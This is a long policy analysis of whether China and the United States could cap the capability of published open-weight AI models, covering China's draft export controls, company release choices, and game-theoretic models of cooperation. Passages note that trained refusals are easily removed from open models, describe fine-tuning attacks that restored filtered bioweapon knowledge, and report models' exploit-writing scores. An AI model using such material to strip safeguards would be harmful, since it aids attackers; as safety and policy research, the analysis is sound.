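Webster expects Beijing to curb open releases only if the risks come to outweigh the benefits. Webster thinks dissidents' use of open models to organise is unlikely to prompt the Communist Party to act, although people often suggest it will. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of Chinese citizens has to pass several identity checks on closely watched platforms, and Chinese developers train some political discipline into the weights before release.

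Cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger for restrictions on publication. A serious attack with a Chinese model could damage Chinese systems or China's reputation, and Webster compares the likely recriminations to those over Covid. But a stronger model does not by itself create a new threat. When Mythos found old flaws in widely used software, Anthropic's security experts were running it with a lot of computing power. An open release would put China in new danger only if some group already had the skill, money and motive to attack it and needed just a better model. Officials may doubt that many such groups exist.

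A demonstration that an AI model could help create a new pathogen might alarm China's leaders more, even if it took place in a laboratory. Webster points out that they could respond without a ban, by requiring developers to keep dangerous material out of the training data or to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Filtering the data would protect an open model better, since users can easily remove trained refusals.

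Chinese officials may also think it is safe to wait. If Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, Americans will probably run into a new danger first, and Beijing can stop the next Chinese release. This strategy is reasonable if the lag is long but becomes risky as it shortens. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed closed models by only 64 days. With a lag that short, the danger would have to appear, and officials would have to recognise it and act, within about two months.

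### What companies choose

ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, though no law requires it to. Alibaba has changed its policy several times. It published most of its Qwen models but kept Qwen 3 Max for paying customers. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that its technical team wanted to publish everything, while managers cared more about income from selling access. Alibaba then kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, but with Qwen 3.8 it returned to publishing the weights of its "Max" models. Like Moonshot, it asked outside companies that host the model for a share of their revenue. In November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

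Business reasons explain Alibaba's latest change at least as well as government pressure does, although the change came a month after the government proposed new export controls. Alibaba had already closed its best models before the proposal. It also runs one of China's largest cloud services, so it can run the models for customers on its own machines and sell those customers other products.

The start-ups have had better reasons to publish. Zhipu's flagship model was closed in 2024, but its managers changed their minds after seeing the attention DeepSeek's R1 received. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said they realised a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from hosted access and partnerships. He also thought publishing was Zhipu's only way into the American market, because customers there would not trust a Chinese company's hosted service. They can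 run downloaded weights on their own machines without sending Zhipu their data.

A shortage of chips adds to the incentive to publish. A start-up without enough chips both to train its next model and to serve users of its current one can publish the current model's weights and let other companies serve it. American chip controls may therefore make Chinese companies more willing to publish, while limiting what they can train. If the start-ups obtained many more chips, they could earn more by keeping their best models to themselves. Their investors might also press them to do this. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) mentions a report that DeepSeek had just raised $15 billion ahead of a planned stock market listing.

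Still, premise 3 holds if even one company publishes. Suppose five companies have models above a ceiling, and each independently has a 30% chance of publishing its model. The chance that all five hold back is 0.7^5, or about 17%, which leaves about an 83% chance that at least one publishes. The 30% is invented, and real companies influence one another. But commercial caution would protect a ceiling only if every capable developer held back, whereas a government order could stop all of them at once.

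### From private meetings to a public draft

Chinese officials had begun work on such an order, or at least on the legal means for one, by the first half of 2026. That date comes from *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, CCTV. Lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that officials consulted leading companies and kept adjusting the technical criteria as the industry changed.

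In May, Chen Bing of Nankai University publicly proposed sorting open-source technology into three tiers, at a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property division. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only file a notice with regulators. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls. Developers would generally not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only within strict limits.

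Huang Li, another scholar, would decide which models can be published by how dangerous they are. Huang's proposed "negative list" would bar developers from publishing any model that could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or that could help find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the second test would cover many models. In Anthropic's checks after the June order, even its small Haiku 4.5 model reproduced a demonstration of a software exploit.

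In early July the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The talks also covered models the companies had not yet released, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The options went as far as barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

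Xi Jinping seemed to take the opposite side on 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, when he told the conference in Shanghai that China must encourage "open source and openness". Many listeners took this as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk. Webster disagrees, noting that the phrase goes back to a 2017 AI plan, written before today's language models existed. In the same speech Xi called for stronger awareness of risk and for measures against losing control of AI. Chinese leaders have long paired development with security in this way, and Webster concludes that they had not yet decided how to balance the two.

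The ministry's meetings did not stop the next big release. In the official press, Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) hailed Kimi K3 on 21 July as the largest open model in the world. Moonshot published the weights six days later, a day ahead of schedule.

### What Announcement No. 48 covers

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the list of technologies that Chinese organisations may not export or may export only with permission. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The AI entries cover large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing.

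The list separates prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, from restricted ones, which a company can apply for a licence to export. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, but only restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find vulnerabilities. The ministry is concerned that terrorists, criminals or hostile groups could use malicious-code tools against power systems, defence companies or government networks.

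Whether the draft would prohibit or only restrict the export of a large model can depend on its training data. It would prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", the class below it, whatever the model's size. It would also restrict the export of agents above a certain level of performance, and prohibit the export of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work.

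The draft also sets numerical criteria for frontier models, whose core technology would need an export licence. Yuyuan Tantian lists the criteria as more than 10^26 FLOP of computation, more than 2 trillion parameters, and capability among the global top ten. According to Stan's report, a model would have to meet only one of them. The abandoned American AI Diffusion Rule and California's SB 53 also use the 10^26 figure.

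Kimi K3 shows how far apart the tests can be. Its 2.8 trillion parameters put it above the second line. But it uses only 104 billion of them for each token, so by the usual formula Moonshot would have needed this much text to reach the first:

10^26 / (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 tokens

That is 160 trillion tokens, more than three times the 50 trillion assumed for the earlier example model. A company could avoid the parameter test by building a slightly smaller model. The top-ten test is harder to avoid, but it is also harder to apply because a model's rank depends on the benchmark and on what competitors released that week. Exporters would have to make the first judgement themselves.

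The bar for a top-ten test also rises as models improve, and the ministry promises to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. The draft is therefore better at covering valuable models than dangerous ones. A model that can guide someone through a cyberattack could drop out of the top ten within a year and still be just as useful to the attacker. The rules on hacking tools and sensitive data have this weakness to a lesser extent, if at all.

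### How the draft treats open releases

The announcement alarmed foreign users of Chinese models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) described anxiety that Beijing might "pull the plug" on tools that many start-ups and research institutions depended on. Other reports stressed that approval would be nearly automatic. The ministry's answers to reporters, published in full in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), settle most of the disagreement.

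The ministry says that companies publishing AI technology as open source will get "automatic licensing" or similar treatment, so that they can in most cases export as soon as they file. Technology that is already public, through an open release or an academic paper, would fall outside the controls altogether. The ministry also leaves out several ways of selling a restricted model's services:

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
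|---|---|
| Keeps offering a model whose weights are already public | No control |
| Publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Automatic licence, usually on filing |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers | Needs a licence |
| Sells access through an API (a connection for other software), a website or an app | No control |
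| Exports a prohibited technology | Forbidden |

The draft, like the American AI Diffusion Rule, restricts privately transferring weights to one foreign customer more strictly than publishing the same weights to the world. Officials who wanted only to prevent misuse would restrict publication more strictly.

The draft is thus much softer on frontier models than Chen Bing's proposal. Chen wanted a security assessment before a developer published a frontier model, while the ministry proposes a filing. The two proposals are closer in their strictest categories, as the ministry's prohibited category resembles Chen's tier of core technology. Automatic licensing presumably would not help a developer whose model fell into the prohibited category. Liu Hongmei, one of the lawyers Yuyuan Tantian interviewed, says that companies may not export prohibited technologies and can apply for licences only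 for restricted ones.

Even with an automatic licence, a Chinese developer would have to tell the ministry before publishing a model, whereas an American developer can publish under current export law without telling anyone first. The filing would give Chinese officials a chance to object informally, even if they had no formal ground for refusal. They could also turn it into a review later by changing how they treat open releases, without creating a new system. The Straits Times columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the draft as Beijing making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, though it is not doing so now.

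A review might not catch the right models. Yuyuan Tantian argues that testing a model for danger costs far less than training one, so governments and independent researchers can do it without a frontier laboratory's resources. That is true of ordinary tests, but a worst-case test of an open model, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, takes unusual skill and software. The Wire China warns that without reliable measures of dangerous ability, some judgements may be wrong, and that an open model cleared under a badly set threshold spreads worldwide.

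### What has happened since October

The licensing rules are still a proposal. Public comment closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December. But a registration requirement in the announcement took effect at once. Until the final list comes into force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register it on a ministry website. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way on 16 October.

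The registration form suits an ordinary sale much better than an open release. It has fields for the recipient, destination country and expected price, but anyone in any country can download an open model for free. The exports that need registration include licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. The announcement does not list open-source publication among them, but an open licence arguably counts as such licensing, and DeepSeek and MiniMax seem to have read it that way.

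Within a week, Yuyuan Tantian reported that both companies had registered and had completed their open releases and overseas licensing. During the interim period, the announcement requires companies to register before exporting but does not require approval, although Stan's English report says the two companies obtained the "rights" to do this, which sounds like official approval. Cailian Press's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) adds that MiniMax's registration covered some recently released models and some about to be released, so MiniMax evidently did not have to wait until each model was public and register it separately.

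The founder of an AI start-up told Cailian Press that smaller companies had previously held back abroad because they could not tell what was allowed. If others felt the same, a clear filing procedure could lead to more open releases. The founder sells to foreign businesses and so had reason to welcome the news, but uncertainty tends to deter small companies more than large ones with lawyers.

GLM-5.3 was a harder test of Beijing's tolerance. In August, Webster asked whether Chinese officials would accept an open release as capable as Mythos. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos, at least in building complete attacks, and Z.ai at first limited it to selected security partners. But EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that by 22 October anyone could download the weights, less than a week after the ministry proposed restricting AI tools for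 finding vulnerabilities.

A few weeks earlier, an attacker had reportedly used a DeepSeek model to break into large South Korean banks. Beijing did not stop GLM-5.3's release despite that incident and the model's own abilities. Officials may have judged that the months of restricted access had given defenders enough time, or that Chinese defenders would gain as much from the model as attackers. They may also have had no finished procedure for blocking a release.

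Moonshot's next release shows no sign of a slowdown either. The company published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model in July. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, according to The Next Web, and published the weights 12 days later, on 4 November. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data, the kind of precaution Webster thought officials might prefer to a ban.

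The ministry so far has only a register, so these releases don't show how it would use a licensing power. They do show that Beijing was willing to allow the release of very capable models while it was writing the rules. The official message had not changed by mid-November. The Chinese-language Global Times' *美国收紧对华AI芯片限制，中国为何反而打开技术大门？* (2026) contrasted American chip restrictions with China's decision not to respond with barriers of its own.

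Premise 3 is therefore true for now, but it depends on a policy that Beijing could reverse quickly. A reversal would not face the constitutional challenge that an American licensing law would. Chinese companies would also find it hard to escape new restrictions by moving abroad, which is how RSA escaped restrictions on encryption, because they must already register before control of a listed technology passes to a foreign owner. Models already published would stay in circulation, so a reversal would affect only later ones.

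### If China applied a limit first

By late November 2026, China had gone further than the United States in regulating the export of frontier weights. The United States had repealed the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing its controls on weights, while China had a registration rule in force and had proposed licences. If the ministry replaced automatic licensing with a real security review, the United States, rather than China, would become the country that does not cooperate.

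Such a review would hold back the best open models less than China's current lead suggests. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, came out 175 days behind closed models, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If those lags were typical and China stopped publishing frontier models, open models would reach each new level of capability about 111 days later, through American companies. Those companies might take longer without Chinese competition, or move faster to win the users Chinese companies left behind.

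Chinese officials would then face the argument that Americans now make about China, that a government can stop its own companies from publishing weights but not foreign ones. Under a strict limit, Moonshot and Z.ai would lose foreign users, and anyone who wanted a stronger open model could wait a few months and download one from Amazon or Meta.

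## What remains of a limit when one country does not apply it

The four premises of the argument that a limit will fail are mostly true now, so a limit that China does not apply cannot hold the world's open models to the level it sets. But the limit may still make open models weaker than they would otherwise be.

### The highest publisher sets the open frontier

In a simple model, a country's best open model is as capable as its developers can make it or as its government allows, whichever is lower. The open frontier is the best of these models from any country. If T is the most capable model a country can train and C is its ceiling, then for countries A and B

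open frontier = max(min(T_A, C_A), min(T_B, C_B))

Suppose country A can train models with capability up to 100 on some arbitrary scale but forbids publishing the weights of any model above 60, while country B can train models up to 85 and has no limit. The most capable open model can then reach 85. A's limit doesn't hold open models to 60, but without it A's developers could publish a model at 100.

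| Case | A's best open model | B's best open model | Open frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceilings | 100 | 85 | 100 |
| A sets a ceiling of 60 | 60 | 85 | 85 |
| A sets a ceiling of 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| No ceilings, and chip controls hold B to 70 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| A sets a ceiling of 60, and chip controls hold B to 70 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| A's developers would publish nothing above 50 anyway | 50 | 85 | 85 |

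A's ceiling lowers the open frontier only if A's developers would otherwise publish something better than B's best model. If they would stop at 50 anyway, a ceiling of 60 changes nothing. While B is at 85, a ceiling of 60 lowers the open frontier no further than a ceiling of 85 would, although it restricts A's developers much more. Chip controls alone don't lower the open frontier, because A's developers can still publish at 100. Chip controls and A's ceiling together lower it to 70.

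The United States is currently close to the last case in the table, because its companies keep their strongest models closed. As of 3 December 2026, the best American open model scored 323 on the index used earlier, and the best Chinese one scored 337. An American ceiling of 300 would have blocked Amazon's Ergo but left the highest open score at 337, whereas a Chinese ceiling of 300 would have lowered it to 323. An American ceiling would therefore matter mainly if an American company published a much stronger model than it does now.

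The model leaves out the effects that countries have on one another. Open developers build on each other's published work, so a ceiling in A could also slow developers in B. Alternatively, B's developers might publish more to win the users that A's developers had lost. The model also treats capability as a single number, but models can be better at some tasks than others. If A's open models are best at biology and B's are best at hacking, a ceiling in A could lower the open frontier in biology without lowering it in hacking.

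A third country can limit what B's cooperation achieves. If B also adopts a ceiling of 60 but C has none and can train models up to 70, the open frontier is 70. France could be such a country, since it is home to Mistral, which Brookings lists among the main open-weight developers.

Theft bypasses ceilings. A's developers still train a model at 100 and keep it on their servers, and if someone steals the weights and posts them, the open frontier rises to 100. A thief who doesn't post the weights still has the model, though the open frontier stays where it was. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) concludes that restricting weights hinders less capable attackers but does very little against anyone who can train a model or steal one.

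### How the number of developers matters

A country without a ceiling may have several developers who could publish, and only one of them has to do so to raise the open frontier. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this kind of situation. If several people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each acts on their own judgement of whether it would do good, then whether it happens depends on the most optimistic person. The more people there are, the likelier it is that somebody overestimates the benefits of a harmful action and goes ahead.

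In their model, an action has a true value V, and each of N people estimates V with some random error. If V is negative and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one person acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten developers each have a 10% chance of publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If a limit stops five of them, the chance falls to 41%.

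Developers face the same decision with each new generation of models. If a new generation arrives every six months and the odds stay the same, ten developers would take an average of 1.5 generations to produce a dangerous release, and five would take 2.4. Stopping half of the ten would delay the first dangerous release by a little over five months on average.

Everyone in the model wants what is best for all, but some misjudge it. If the harm is as large as the typical error (one standard deviation), each person has a 16% chance of misjudging, and with four people there is about an even chance that at least one of them acts. Real developers also gain users and attention by publishing, which raises the odds.

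A count of likely publishers can also miss someone. Bostrom and colleagues write that until the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it.

The formula assumes that developers decide independently, but those in one country share a government. Suppose a country has ten developers and its government has a 50% chance of allowing publication, in which case each developer has a 20% chance of publishing. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one release falls from 65% to 45%. If five of the developers were in a second country whose government decided separately with the same odds, the chance would be 56%.

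Developers may also share mistakes. If they all rely on a test that misses some danger, they may all judge the same harmful model to be safe, and stopping half of them would achieve little. One developer's restraint can also encourage another to publish, because the second can win the users the first gave up. In the extreme case, exactly one of the ten always publishes, so a release is certain even though each developer still has only a 10% chance of publishing.

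Standards also differ between companies. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues would have each developer demand stronger evidence of benefit when others could also act. In one version of their model, someone deciding alone should act on any estimated benefit above zero, but each of two people should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for one above 1. By this reasoning, a developer should be more cautious when it sees rivals holding back similar models, though a commercial developer is more likely to see an opening in the market.

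The same mathematics is a reason not to let any one participant veto a release, because the most pessimistic participant would then block many good ones. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends unilateral action in general. For open models, whether unilateral release is justified depends on the model. Most published models do little harm, so a limit on all of them would lose many benefits to prevent a few dangerous releases.

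### Time for defenders

A partial limit can at best delay a dangerous open model. In the example with A and B, suppose each country's models improve by 30 points a year. B's developers would reach 100 six months after A's, so A's ceiling would delay an open model at that level by six months. If chip controls had held B to 70, the delay would be a year.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available to defenders an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon have some dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of the ability or by testing the best closed models early enough to foresee the ability.

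Toner supports modest delays but opposes trying to contain a fixed ability indefinitely. As the computing power it needs falls, a government trying to contain it would have to watch more people and smaller machines each year. The Knight First Amendment Institute compares the problem to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, which took a treaty, an international inspectorate and decades of diplomacy. Those limits were somewhat enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

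During the buffer, defenders could build the newest AI abilities into security software before attackers get them, and help companies that run power grids or water systems secure their networks. Toner suggests preparing for biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She stresses that she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as sketches.

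A delay is useful even if it is shorter than defenders need. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to replace vulnerable systems after a closed model becomes able to attack them, and open models trail closed ones by five months. The hospitals would be exposed to attackers with open models for seven months. A limit that added three months to the lag would cut this to four months.

The benefit of a delay depends on whether defenders use it. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability and describes it as a short window in which those with access to the best closed models can prepare. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert asks how much important software people can repair in a few months of private access to a model like Mythos, and what will never get fixed. A longer delay will not protect software that nobody maintains.

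Toner also warns that the buffer could be too short if AI advances quickly and several new threats arrive together. It could disappear suddenly if someone found a technique that made already published models much better at hacking, which no limit on new releases would prevent.

### The cost of running a very large model

Someone who downloads a very large model still needs machines to run it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the cloud company Lambda spread them over 16 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Another hosting company, Northflank, reports that Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends 64 or more GPUs for a service with many users.

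Lambert estimated that a model of eight trillion parameters, his guess at the size of Mythos, would need about 100 H100s, costing around $10,000 a day. At that rate of $100 per chip, 16 chips for Kimi K3 would cost about $1,600 a day, which would deter most amateurs but not a criminal group expecting a large ransom. Lambert expects models like Mythos to make the best attackers stronger without giving a powerful weapon to every teenager with an internet connection.

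An attacker can avoid most of this cost by paying a host for each request, but the host may notice the misuse and cut the attacker off.

Patient attackers have a cheaper way to run the model privately. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user's post on Hugging Face, proposes running the model mainly from the ordinary memory of a used server. This is feasible because Kimi K3 uses only a small part of its weights for each token. The server would still have to read about 58 gigabytes of weights per token, and its memory supplies roughly 400 gigabytes a second, so the model would write about seven tokens a second. At that speed, it would take about four days to write 2.5 million tokens, the most AISI allowed for one attempt at a narrow hacking task.

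The cost barrier also weakens quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on several kinds of benchmark has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. If that continued, performance that now costs an attacker $1,600 a day would cost $16 to $64 a day in two years. Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

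### Publishing a model without its dangerous knowledge

A developer can also publish a capable model that lacks a particular dangerous ability. The earlier finding that filtering training data protects against hostile fine-tuning better than defences added later comes from a biology experiment in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, removing documents about dangerous biology from some of the training sets.

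The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The stricter version removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of those used in the main stage of training. In the other version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final stage and put back the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but draw on the kind of knowledge a bioweapon maker would need. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these questions, but about as well on general tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But they could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example from a web search.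 None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

The fine-tuning used about a two-thousandth as much text as the original training, which is a small attack for a well-funded group. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many parameters as these models, and a much larger model may be able to work out some missing facts from what it knows. The method is most useful against people who have neither the right documents nor the skill to retrain a model.

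Moonshot tried something similar for hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. As that training increased, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in the training text and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

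Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to exploit the flaw to run arbitrary code. The version without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The extra training added 57 percentage points, and the removals reduced that gain by about a sixth.

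The released model failed on 19% of tasks, twice the other version's 9.5%. An attacker might make up most of the difference by trying again. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, the released model's 81% success rate within three attempts would mean about 42% per attempt, and it would reach 90% with between four and five attempts. But some tasks are probably beyond it, and more attempts would not help with those.

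A rival's open model also reduced the effect of Moonshot's restraint. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. If no other open model did better, the removals lowered the highest open score from 90.5% to 85.7%, about half as much as they lowered Moonshot's own score.

These results support the earlier doubts about filtering as a defence against hacking. Defenders also lose the ability that the developer removes, and Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure old software that gets little attention. Still, a developer gives up much less by filtering a model than by not publishing it, so developers may filter where no law requires them to. Moonshot, which is based in a country with no ceiling, told reporters that it aims not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability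 in new Kimi model* (2026)). It counts closed models in that frontier, and says K3.1 Pro is behind some that have been public for at least three months.

### What the limit costs the country that applies it

In the example with A and B, anyone in A who needs open weights can choose between a domestic model at 60 and a foreign one at 85, and many will choose the foreign one. A's developers then lose customers at home and abroad, and the gap widens each year that B's models improve while A's ceiling stays the same.

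Brookings compares a ban on Chinese open models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less innovation at home while Chinese carmakers came to dominate other markets. A capability limit on American open models would be worse for American developers in one respect because, unlike a tariff, it would not protect them from foreign competition in their home market. Lambert expects that if the United States stopped building the best open models, another country would become the centre of the technology and the United States would lose its influence over it.

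Some users have no good closed alternative. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, which uses both kinds of model, needs open weights for confidential material that cannot leave its own systems and for authorised security tests that commercial models often refuse. Brookings gives the example of a search and rescue drone that cannot wait for a reply from a distant server. Many of these jobs don't need a model near the frontier and could continue under a high capability limit, but a low limit would push the more demanding users towards foreign models.

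If A imposed a ceiling, its researchers who need open weights could still study B's models, but they would depend on B's developers to keep publishing them. A's government could reduce the damage by arranging for vetted researchers to examine closed models at the companies that built them, though this would help a national institute more than a doctoral student with no connections.

Users who depend on foreign models also have to accept licences such as Kimi K3's, which *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes as restrictive. American companies that dislike the terms can look for an American open model of similar strength, but a low ceiling on capability would make it illegal to publish one.

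These drawbacks depend on where the ceiling is set. On the figures for 3 December, an American ceiling of 340 would have restricted open developers little at first, because no existing open model exceeded it. It would still have stopped an American company from publishing an open model as strong as Claude Fable 5.2. But once a Chinese open model passed 340, the ceiling would hold back American developers without making the best open model any less capable. The government could avoid that only by raising the ceiling to match Chinese releases.

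## Whether a common limit could be agreed and checked

An American ceiling would stay effective longer if China applied the same one. Whether China would do so depends on what each country gains from a common limit and whether each could tell that the other was complying.

### When countries hold back together

Some goods benefit every country, including those that did nothing to provide them. Each country is tempted to leave the work to others, and no world government can make it contribute. In a chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006), the economist Scott Barrett argues that agreements on such goods therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must be better off keeping the agreement than breaking it.

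Barrett's later book, *Why Cooperate?*, sorts these goods by how countries provide them, in a table that AI Impacts (2016) reproduces. Countries provide "mutual restraint" goods by not doing something, such as using or testing nuclear weapons. This restraint needs no funding but is hard to enforce. Barrett classes disease eradication separately, as "weakest link", because the result depends on whichever country does least. A ceiling on open models has features of both, since countries provide it by holding back and the capability of open models depends on whichever country holds back least. It is more fragile than nuclear restraint in one respect, because a company that publishes weights gives them to everyone, whereas a state that builds a bomb keeps it.

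A threat of punishment can hold an agreement together if it is severe enough that a country would rather comply, and credible because the countries imposing it would be better off punishing a breach than ignoring it. Barrett finds that two countries can meet both conditions more easily than many. The United States and Canada could each promise to clean up the Great Lakes only as long as the other did. Neither would want to go on alone, so each would believe the other's threat to stop. In a larger group, members who stop cooperating to punish one defector hurt themselves more, so their threat is less credible. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the members went ahead without it.

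Trade sanctions can put pressure on countries that refuse a common limit. In *Book Review*, Anomaly (2009) recounts Barrett's comparison of Kyoto with the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Once enough countries had signed, Montreal imposed trade sanctions on those that refused to comply, and the sanctions did more damage as membership grew. Kyoto's limits applied to only 38 rich countries. Anomaly adds that complying with Montreal also required less sacrifice, because cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals it controlled. The closest substitute for open weights is a hosted model, which is good enough for many users but not for those who have to run a model on their own machines.

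### Four outcomes for the United States and China

Suppose both countries could adopt a ceiling just above the best open models already published, since neither can recall those.

| Who applies the ceiling | Open frontier | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Stays at the ceiling, unless a third country's developers pass it | Less misuse; loses little at first, because its strongest models are already closed | Less misuse; its start-ups lose their main way of winning foreign users |
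| Neither | Keeps rising, led for now by Chinese models | Cheap models for its businesses and researchers; more misuse | Keeps its influence abroad; more misuse |
| Only the United States | Keeps rising with Chinese models | Loses users and influence, with almost as much misuse | Gains those users; more misuse |
| Only China | Keeps rising with American models, perhaps a few months later | Gains users; more misuse | Loses users and influence, with almost as much misuse |

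Whether the first outcome would last depends on how the harm from publishing compares with the benefits. Let h be the harm to a country when anyone publishes a dangerous model, b its benefit from publishing when the other country also publishes, m its larger benefit from being the only publisher, and l its loss when only the other country publishes. The table shows one country's result, using invented values of b = 2, m = 5 and l = 3.

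| What happens | Formula | h = 1 | h = 4 | h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both publish | b − h | 1 | −2 | −8 |
| It alone publishes | m − h | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| It alone holds back | −l − h | −4 | −7 | −13 |

When the harm is 1, both countries do better by publishing and have no reason to agree on a limit. When it is 4, they face a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off with a common limit but each could gain 1 by breaking it. When it is 10, neither gains from a breach as long as the other complies, but a country will still publish if it doubts that the other will comply, because holding back alone is its worst result. At that level of harm, a country should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If the harm were 20, a chance of one in four would be enough.

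An agreement can survive even in the prisoner's dilemma, because developers release new models every few months. Suppose each country would stop complying for good once the other broke the limit. A country that broke it would then gain 1 on the first generation of models and lose 2 on every later one. It would make no net gain if its government valued each generation at least a third as much as the one before.

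Biological weapons are the danger most likely to fit the right-hand column, since a pandemic would reach both countries whoever published the model. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei suggests that limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. China would be harder to persuade to accept a common limit on hacking ability. Webster points out that China was already very exposed to sabotage and espionage by hostile states, so a better hacking model changes the form of a problem it already has.

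The United States and China would also need a way to deter third countries from breaking the limit. If France's Mistral published a model above the ceiling, they could threaten to resume publishing such models too, but doing so would add to the danger they had agreed to prevent. Refusing to sell chips to that country would be closer to the Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions. This threat would be weak against China because the United States already denies it most advanced chips. The United States could instead offer China chips as a reward for complying, but more chips would also help China train stronger models, including ones it never published.

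### Detecting a breach

A breach would be obvious because the developer would have to publish the weights. The other government could download and test them within hours, without sending inspectors. But a penalty could not undo the release and could only discourage the next one, so the agreement would depend more on preventing breaches than on proving them.

A limit on publication would be much easier to check than a limit on training, because it would not prohibit training a powerful model in secret. To check a limit on training, inspectors would have to know where the chips are, and even the number of smuggled chips in China is uncertain by a factor of more than five. However, a limit on publication would not prevent what Amodei fears most, a secret model in the hands of an authoritarian army.

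Leaks are harder to judge. If a model's weights appeared on an anonymous website, the developer's government could blame a thief or a disgruntled employee, and the other side might never find out whether officials had approved the release. The agreement could avoid the question by holding each country responsible for any model trained on its territory, however the weights got out. Governments would then have a reason to make developers protect their weights, though a country could be punished for a theft the other side carried out.

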